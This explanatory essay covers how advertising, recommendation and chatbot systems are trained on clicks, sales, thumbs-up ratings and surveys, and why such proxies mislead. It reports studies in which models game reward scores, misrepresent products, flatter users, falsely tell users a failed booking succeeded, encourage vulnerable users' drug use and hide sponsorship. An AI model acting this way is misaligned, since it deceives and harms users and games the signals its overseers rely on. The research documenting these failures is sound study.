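Once a platform has shown an advertisement a few million times, it has little left to learn about that advertisement's overall click-through rate. The typical error in the estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of impressions, so a hundred times as much data makes the error ten times smaller. The money lost by choosing the wrong advertisement falls even faster, because for small errors the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

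The Yahoo experiments described earlier show a similar pattern. The best algorithm with all the data got only about 21% more clicks than the best one with 1% of it. Google's engineers also found that adding older clicks helped less and less. These results suggest that a new competitor wouldn't need to match an established company's archive, but it would still need a steady supply of fresh clicks, which is hard to get without many users.

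Large platforms keep an advantage in rare cases, such as unusual searches, where even they have few examples. They can also test improvements faster, since they might collect as many impressions in minutes as a small platform would in months.

Small improvements are also worth more to a large company. A change that raises revenue by 0.1% brings in $100 million a year for a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, but only $1 million for one with $1 billion. The larger company can afford dozens of engineers to look for such changes, so its lead could last even if both companies had enough data.

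None of this evidence compares competing platforms directly, so it can't show how much of a company's market power comes from click data. Courts have looked at other sources of that power. AdExchanger reports that Google will not have to break up its advertising business after being declared an online monopolist, and that Amazon faces a federal lawsuit over the prices it charged advertisers.

### What small advertisers gain

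Accurate targeting matters most to businesses with few potential customers. Suppose a small company sells left-handed scissors at a profit of $15 a pair, before advertising costs. Each impression costs half a cent, and one in every 1,000 impressions shown to left-handed people leads to a sale. If 10% of the audience is left-handed, the company pays $50 in advertising for each sale and loses money. If a platform can find an audience that is half left-handed, the cost falls to $10 a sale. A supermarket gains much less from targeting, because almost everybody buys food.

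A small company couldn't collect enough clicks to find this audience by itself, but a platform can apply what it has learned from other advertisers. At Yahoo, applying what the algorithm learned from one article to others helped when data was scarce but not when it was plentiful. New and small advertisers have little data, so they probably benefit most from a platform's pooled data.

The platform keeps some of the gain. Better predictions can raise the price of an impression because they also identify the rival advertisements that people would click on, as in the example of the two yarn shops. Small advertisers also come to depend on the platform that can find their customers. If the scissors company moved to a smaller platform with lower prices, it couldn't take the trained model with it, and it might have to pay for thousands of wasted impressions before the new platform could find left-handed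 people as well as the old one did.

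## What happens when language models are trained on clicks, sales or approval?

The ranking systems in the earlier sections choose among advertisements that people have written. A language model can write new ones, which gives a company far more to choose from. A model with three sensible choices for each word of a 20-word advertisement for running shoes can produce about 3.5 billion versions (3²⁰). It can also invent a misleading claim, whereas a ranking system can favour one only if somebody has submitted it.

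The company can't test billions of versions on real people, so it needs a second model to predict which ones will get clicks. The writing model can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

### How Meta trained a model to write for clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a language model for a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text, to write text that gets more clicks. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of each advertisement. Meta then shows people the versions that do best.

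Jiang and colleagues first needed examples that showed the effect of the wording alone. An advertisement for shoes and one for a house get different click-through rates (CTRs) for many reasons besides their text. But many advertisers had already tried several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of these texts, all written by people, and marked the text with the higher CTR in each pair as better.

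They then trained a reward model to give each text a score, r. The predicted chance that the first text gets a higher CTR than the second is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). If one shoe advertisement scores 0.9 and another scores 0.5, that chance is 60%. The loss is 0.51 if the first advertisement does get the higher CTR and 0.91 if it doesn't. The researchers also tried predicting each text's CTR directly, but that model ranked similar texts less accurately.

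The reward model picked the better text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Noisy labels probably explain part of the low accuracy. The researchers required only 2,000 impressions per text, and with that many, two texts with true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would be ranked in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

The last step was reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues started with a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had learned to imitate a set of selected advertisements. It wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring texts more likely. The full objective was:

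reward score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities for different texts have moved from those of the imitation model. Penalising drift discourages strange texts, for which the reward model's scores are least reliable. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. If α is 0.005 per word, then ignoring drift, a 20-word text with a score of 1.0 gets a reward of 0.9, and a 60-word text with a score of 1.1 gets 0.8.

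Despite the penalties, the reward score kept rising after a certain point in training while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the reward score was a proxy for clicks, which are themselves a proxy for sales. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a version of the model from earlier in training, which they chose with a second reward model and a small number of human comparisons.

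### What the advertising test measured

For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The size of the effect is uncertain, since the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the relative increase of about 0.7% to 13%.

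Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text, although they didn't create more advertisements. This suggests they liked what it wrote. The extra versions also gave Meta more to choose from, so some of the additional clicks may have come from that and not from better writing.

Jiang and colleagues say in a footnote that the true goal is usually conversions. They used clicks because conversions are so rare that the conversion rate is much noisier than the click-through rate. They call the higher click-through rate a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they did not report sales, and the extra clicks may have come from people who were only curious.

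They didn't report whether the texts were true either. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, and they know their own products, so they could have caught invented claims. But they might not have objected to exaggerations that increased sales.

A later system at Meta relied less on the reward model. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, left the writing model unchanged and guided it with a predictor trained on past A/B tests. The writing model proposed five variants of a human-written text, the predictor ranked them, and the writing model used the ranking to write five more. After human review, the best candidates went into a live test that gradually moved traffic towards the winners, as the bandit algorithms at Yahoo did.

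The main test compared 40 AI-refined texts with 10 human ones. The best AI-refined text got 45.1% more engagement than the best human text, and two further tests gave 46.7% and 36.2%. Comparing the best texts favours the AI because it had four times as many entries. The top six were all AI-refined, but that would happen about 24% of the time even if the two groups were equally good.

The text that the predictor ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, but its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human-written one. A company can therefore find texts that win clicks with a fairly poor predictor, if it can write many candidates cheaply and test them on real users.

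### When an audience picks the winner

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did check whether messages were truthful, although they used simulated audiences. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each chose between the two. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the reasons people gave. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check for problems in messages about 1,024 new items per task. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, with the relative change in brackets.

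| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
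| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |

Most of the rates rose, but some of the large relative increases represent very few messages. Llama's 14.0% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more sales pitches in 1,024. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49. One of its posts said that a bombing had killed 80 people, although the article said at least 78. Llama's posts had much more disinformation to begin with, and training reduced it to a rate fairly similar to Qwen's final rate.

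The paper's summary combines results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales for Llama trained on winners with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama trained on winners and reasons. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, are both for Qwen trained on winners and reasons.

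A gain of 7.5% here means that the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, not that sales, votes or engagement rose by 7.5%. Misrepresentation didn't always lead to success. After training on winning sales pitches, Qwen was 57.1% more likely to misrepresent the product, but its win rate was only 50.08%.

El and Zou tested one result on real people by asking which of two product descriptions would make someone more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate in the simulation, so the simulated customers seem to have predicted human preferences between sales pitches well. They didn't run the same check for elections or social media. People also labelled 100 of the messages by hand, and 88 of their labels matched GPT-4o's.

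The results depended partly on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age and income, populism still rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The simulated audiences also saw only the messages, so they could not catch an invented detail. A real customer who buys a "silicone" watch case and finds that it is made of something else can return it and leave a bad review.

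### Training on a thumbs-up

A chatbot company can also train its model on users' approval. A thumbs-up is as easy to collect as a click and has a similar weakness, since someone may like an answer that is false or bad for them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The original model, which had been through safety training, almost never did this.

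At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, so Williams and colleagues reduced the proportion to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple example shows why training would favour this. Suppose 2% of users give a thumbs-up only for encouragement, and the other 98% only for sensible advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone gets a thumbs-up from 2% of users, and one that always gives sensible advice gets one from 98%. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can get 100% by giving each group what it approves of. An advertising system has the same kind of incentive to show scams to the people most likely to click on them.

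This behaviour is hard to detect with ordinary tests. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking.

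All the users in these experiments were simulated, and most of the tests used a model with only 8 billion weights. The vulnerable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the researchers got similar results without giving the model these hints. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users, but they don't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour.

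### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

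In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Bing's bug had also looked like a success by short-term measures, but OpenAI was misled even though its users were giving explicit approval and not just clicking.

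OpenAI's evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also decided to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

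### Advertisements in chatbots

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

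To choose an advertisement, a language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries based on what the user might want to buy. Other software finds matching advertisements, scores them and enters the best into an auction. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of someone who asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand. The orchestrator might search for shoes for a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two. It may also find nothing suitable, and OpenAI counts showing no advertisement as a success.

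OpenAI says it puts users first. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, OpenAI's advertising product lead, Asad Awan, says the goal is "generating user value" and not longer visits. The orchestrator assesses an advertisement's usefulness to the user before its value to the advertiser. OpenAI has also told advertisers that the system aims to maximise value for both users and advertisers.

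None of these accounts gives a formula for user value, whereas clicks and purchases are easy to count. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, OpenAI offers campaigns that optimise for views, clicks or conversions, and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers get reports on their click-through rates and conversions. OpenAI is also testing ways to measure the extra sales that ads produce by comparing regions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. This would help advertisers measure their gains more accurately, but it wouldn't measure the value to users.

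The company also says that advertisements never influence ChatGPT's answers, and that the orchestrator runs separately from the software that writes those answers. A March 2026 update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reports no effect on the company's measures of user trust and says that few people dismiss the advertisements. OpenAI chose and collected these measures itself. In Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format*, Gartner analyst Andrew Frank says that user trust and value to advertisers are often incompatible objectives in a system that gives advice.

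Outside researchers can at least record which advertisements appear. *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) cites a study that recorded 3,602 advertisements in 127,801 American conversations with ChatGPT, about one for every 35 conversations. Some were only loosely related to the question. For instance, when someone asked how to build muscle, ChatGPT showed an advertisement for high-protein meal kits.

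*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search carry advertisements, and that Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements elsewhere. Anthropic says it will keep advertisements out of conversations with Claude. As of May 2026, the paper's researchers knew of no company that had publicly described an auction for placing sponsored content within the text of an answer.

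In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on a company's advertisement chat with that company's own AI. The company decides what information the agent relies on, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. If advertisers start training these agents on sales, the agents could learn to misrepresent products, as El and Zou's simulated sellers did.

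### Advertisements inside the answer

Researchers have begun to study what would happen if advertisements moved into chatbots' answers. For *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared versions of 258 chatbot conversations that differed only in whether the advertisement appeared before the answer, early or late within it, or after it. People tended to like an answer less when its advertisement was easier to notice. When the advertisement was labelled "Sponsored", their preference shifted towards placing it at the end.

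A company that trained a chatbot on these preferences might therefore teach it to make advertisements less noticeable, particularly if they were unlabelled. Labels don't completely solve the problem. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which many readers failed to recognise a sponsored recommendation even when the chatbot disclosed it.

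Turner-Smith and colleagues couldn't train on real clicks, because nobody had published click records for advertisements inside answers. They had a language model rate advertisements on qualities such as relevance and urgency, and used a formula to turn the ratings into scores for how likely 30 simulated personalities were to click. A second model learned to predict these scores. Its choice between two advertisements matched people's 86% of the time, and the researchers suggest using its predictions to train models that write advertisements. Those models would be trained to increase predicted simulated clicks, without any data on real clicks or sales.

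AI agents that shop or choose software for people can also encounter advertisements. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tools that put advertisements into the results an agent reads. It cites experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose an item, but models told to favour sponsors did so and could hide the sponsorship from the user. The researchers who ran those experiments wrote the advertisements and instructions themselves, so the results don't show how often commercial agents favour sponsors.

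## How can a system be trained towards a goal that is hard to measure?

Clicks, sales and thumbs-up ratings reach a training program quickly. Suppose instead that the owners of a video app want each user to be glad in a year that they used it. They could ask everyone then, but the answers would lack almost everything that makes clicks good training data.

| Property | Click on a video | Answer a year later |
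|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds | A year |
| Number of labels | One for every impression | At most one per person |
| Credit | Belongs to one impression | Shared among everything the person saw that year |
| Agreement on what counts | An industry standard | People differ on what "glad" should cover |

If the app shows each person 400 videos a day and asks the question once a year, each answer covers 146,000 videos and doesn't show which ones the person was glad to have seen. If a million people get the question and 2% reply, the company has 20,000 labels for 146 billion impressions.

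Experiments would also be slow. The rule of thumb for A/B tests requires 38,400 answers in each arm to detect a rise from 60% to 61% in the share of users who are glad. If 2% of people responded, the company would have to ask 1.9 million people per arm and wait a year for the result. The answers would be hard to interpret too, because one person might think of the recipes they learned and another of the sleep they lost. People who gave up the app in disgust might never see the question.

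Companies therefore train on substitutes that arrive sooner.

### YouTube's changes of objective

YouTube's recommendations once relied heavily on clicks. YouTube says it realised in 2011 that a click didn't mean someone had watched the video. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several promising titles and find only people talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the system, and views immediately fell by 20%.

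*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the change raised long-term retention, the rate at which people keep using a service. But YouTube's account, which the paper cites for this, doesn't mention such a rise.

Watch time counts an evening that someone regrets as much as one they enjoyed. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Suppose one feed leads someone to watch a ten-minute video that they rate five stars and a thirty-minute one that they rate two. Another feed leads them to watch a fifteen-minute video that they rate four stars and a five-minute one that they rate three. The first feed produces more watch time (40 minutes against 20) but less valued watchtime (10 minutes against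 15).

A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, sharing, likes and dislikes. YouTube's help pages now list the algorithm's two goals as long-term viewer satisfaction and helping people find videos they want to watch.

YouTube has not made public how much weight it gives satisfaction relative to viewing time. In a September 2026 interview, Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own, and that the weight of each signal varies between people and over time for the same person. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* notes that he gave no supporting data.

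### Predicting the answers to surveys

Most people ignore surveys, so companies train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's. At the Chinese company Kuaishou, a survey appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of the surveys get a reply, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. If engineers simply added these answers to the training data, the far more numerous clicks and viewing times would outweigh them.

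*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou uses survey answers to train its recommendation system. Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" once they have watched seven seconds or half of it. The answers train a small separate set of weights that training on clicks and viewing times can't change. An extra term in the loss then pushes the main model to rank videos that satisfied people above those that did not. In a seven-day A/B test in two settings, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

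Meta asks Facebook users to rate from one to five how well a short video matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when its earlier rules predicted a good match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on these survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

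Predictions of individual answers can be quite poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are still useful when there are many videos to choose from. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the 10% of videos with the highest predictions would be rated about 0.35 standard deviations above average.

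The wording of the question matters as well. Platforms have found that asking whether people like a post gets very different answers from asking whether it is good for the world. Many people also give nearly everything four or five out of five. YouTube once tried to spread out the answers by offering mostly superlatives as options, with "absolutely outstanding" at the top.

A deeper problem is that these models predict satisfaction largely from behaviour. Meta's survey model takes the main system's predictions of engagement as inputs. It can learn which kinds of engagement tend to go with good ratings, but if people who regret a video behave exactly like those who enjoyed it, the model can't distinguish the two groups. Kuaishou's engineers checked their survey by showing that its answers agreed with behaviour, although the survey is most valuable where the two disagree.

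Some engineers also call engagement "satisfaction". *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which builds on Kuaishou's method, lists watch time, likes and comments among its "user satisfaction metrics". A reported gain in satisfaction may therefore mean only that people watched more.

### Short-term signs of long-term results

A survey during a video can't measure how people will feel in a year. A surrogate index is a formula that predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term measures. Engineers fit it to old data that contains both, then apply it to each group in a new, short experiment.

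Suppose that, in the video app's records, a person's chance of still using it after a year is 20%, plus five percentage points for each day they used it in the first week. If people use the old version on an average of 4.0 days that week and a new version on 4.2, the index predicts that the new version will raise long-term use from 40% to 41%. In principle, the company could predict gladness in the same way. It would have to ask one large group the question after a year, and could then judge many later experiments within a week.

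*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. One is that the new experiment assigns people to versions fairly, which randomisation ensures. The others are harder to meet:

- **Surrogacy.** Once the company knows a person's short-term measures and background, knowing which version they used must add no information about the long-term outcome. If the new version gets its extra visits by sending annoying notifications, people may come more often this week and leave sooner, and the index will miss it.
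- **Comparability.** The relationship in the old data must still hold for the people in the new experiment.

Hidden differences between people also cause errors. Someone with a lot of free time will probably use the app more both this week and next year, so the five points per day partly measure free time, which a new version of the app can't increase. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such differences make the index overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, short-term engagement goes up while retention goes down.

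The method has worked well in some tests. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index matched those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports on 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. A surrogate index used 14 days of data to predict each test's result after 63 days, and the conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. A rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because most of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. The index found 65% of the changes that were worth launching, and 79% of those it picked were worth launching. It never picked a change that had a significantly negative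 effect at 63 days. Since shorter tests let Netflix try more ideas, they were probably worth the loss of accuracy. But the 63-day average included the first 14 days, which made it easier to predict, and the study didn't test whether the index can predict results over a period as long as a year.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities knew about this problem. Most thought that changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. The exceptions included changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and prices. The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate for what a company wants in the long term, which is the short-term value of the same measure. They mostly cared about business outcomes such as the number of daily users,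 so their agreement is weaker evidence about whether people are glad.

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, looked for early signs that someone would become a regular user. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. People who clicked more were more likely to make this change, but mainly because they had seen more images. Once the engineers accounted for the number of images seen, a higher click rate went with a lower chance of becoming a regular user. Saving images and exploring related ones remained good signs.

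The engineers then gave each recommendation credit for what the person did afterwards, with less credit for later actions. If the credit falls by a tenth with each step, a recommendation followed by one save on the first step after it and another on the third gets 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. In an A/B test, rewarding downloads and screenshots in this way raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

Pinterest also penalised images that people opened for less than a second, which improved the overall figures at first. Over a longer period, however, less active users came back less often. Pinterest lowered the threshold for these users to half a second, and the trend turned positive. A stand-in that works on average can therefore fail for a particular group, and a short test may not reveal it.

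A change can also raise a proxy, a measure that predicts a goal, without advancing the goal itself. The shoe company's prize draw did this. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in Alibaba's shopping search. Its system estimates how much a customer's long-term spending would rise if a proxy score rose by a fixed percentage, then adjusts the proxy to maximise that rise. If a 10% increase in one score would raise spending from $100 to $100.50, and the same increase in another would raise it to $102, the second is the better target even if the first predicts spending more accurately. In a 41-day A/B test, the method produced 0.36% more sales by value than the usual proxy. The estimates still come from past behaviour, so a hidden difference between customers can look like an effect of raising the score, and only the A/B test rules that out.

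### Learning from human comparisons

People can often say which of two things is better even when they can't define what makes it better. Engineers can train a reward model on such comparisons. Meta trained one on pairs of advertisements, but used clicks rather than people's judgements to determine which was better.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a system can optimise a reward model's score before quality falls. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the system picked the best of n answers, the large model's score roughly followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants and d² =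 ln n − (n − 1)/n, a measure of drift from the original language model.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of 16 answers then improves the true score by 0.90. The improvement peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.81 with 10,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the true score fell.

Some newer methods train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and Kuaishou uses a version of one such method in its survey system. These methods do not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall when they are used, and Meta's advertising model followed the same pattern.

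Comparisons work best when people can see both options in full. A person can compare two answers in a minute, but nobody can live the same year twice to compare two versions of an app. The people judging have to guess which version would turn out better, and a reward model learns their guesses.

### Written criteria scored by a model

A company can also write down what it considers good and have a model apply the criteria. YouTube does this for news and information, where viewer satisfaction can be a poor measure of quality because some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators use public guidelines to rate videos on questions such as whether a video delivers on its promise, what expertise it needs, and what reputation the speaker has. A model learns to imitate these ratings, then scores all of YouTube's videos. The system promotes news with high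 scores and demotes "borderline" videos, such as those claiming that orange juice cures cancer.

YouTube began to demote borderline videos in 2019 and reports that Americans then spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The drop shows that the scores can change what people watch, but the company's own classifier also decided which videos were borderline, so the figure doesn't test whether the criteria were right. YouTube concedes that there is often no clear consensus on what counts as misinformation.

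Criteria can miss things that depend on the person. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of harassment, which may depend on how two people know each other, so a classifier can pass a message that the recipient finds threatening. Some of the experts they consulted expected generative AI to make scoring cheaper. Generative AI would also make it practical to score every item against a long list of criteria, but creators could then use similar models to find out what earns a high score.

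### Limits and user controls

A company can keep a simple objective and restrict what the system does to pursue it. YouTube has tested a rule against recommending the same video to anyone more than eight times. Such a rule loses some views, because people sometimes click on a later recommendation. One viewer, according to the company's logs, had been recommended a channel's recent uploads 19 times without noticing them.

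Letting users set their own limits avoids having to guess what they want, but on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use any control over ranking other than choosing whom to follow. The default setting matters far more. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes when likes were visible by default. When likes were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden.

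Even rarely used controls can provide good training data. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the "X" that hides a post, and used it to predict which posts other people would dislike. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, some people report posts they disagree with to hide them from others, so platforms limit the weight they give such signals.

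### What the substitutes cost

Platforms lose engagement when they stop ranking by predicted engagement. In the 2020 election experiment, chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Platforms lose much less when they keep predicted engagement and add other signals, and the loss sometimes turns into a gain. The table gives some results that Cunningham, Sigerson and their colleagues collected, with YouTube's own figure for its later result.

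| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube showed fewer tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up 0.5% after two and a half months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Less overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

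These cases are probably not typical. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought published work overstates how often results reverse, because reversals are more interesting.

A short test could easily miss a gradual benefit, though. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a one-week test would capture only about 15% of it and would need about 45 times as many users to detect it as a test that captured the full effect.

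Companies have published much less about revenue. YouTube argues that borderline videos lose it money because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. Alibaba's gain in sales shows that a better substitute can make money, but sales were already Alibaba's goal.

The recent trials at Kuaishou, Meta and Pinterest all raised engagement along with their other measures. They don't show that satisfaction and engagement always rise together, because companies choose which changes to keep and publish. Pinterest set the weights of its new signals so that immediate engagement would not fall. A change that made people more satisfied but led them to use the app less would not have met that requirement, so these trials can't show how much engagement a company would lose by giving satisfaction more priority.

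### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, each under 30 seconds, reminding viewers that it was late. From 29 April to 6 May, the app raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

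In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign ended.

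The researchers' explanation is that the campaign, which was meant to reduce late-night use, accidentally tested what people like. The app had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they enjoyed them. The reminders gave these users more, and the system learned about their tastes from what they watched. It then chose videos that kept them watching longer. Bandit algorithms do this kind of exploration deliberately.

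The changes in people's feeds mostly fit this account. Recommendations moved towards topics popular with fans of celebrity videos, such as games and anime, and away from books and cars. Use of live streams, which were not part of the campaign, stayed the same. People who never opened the app at night also showed no change, as expected if the campaign caused the rise.

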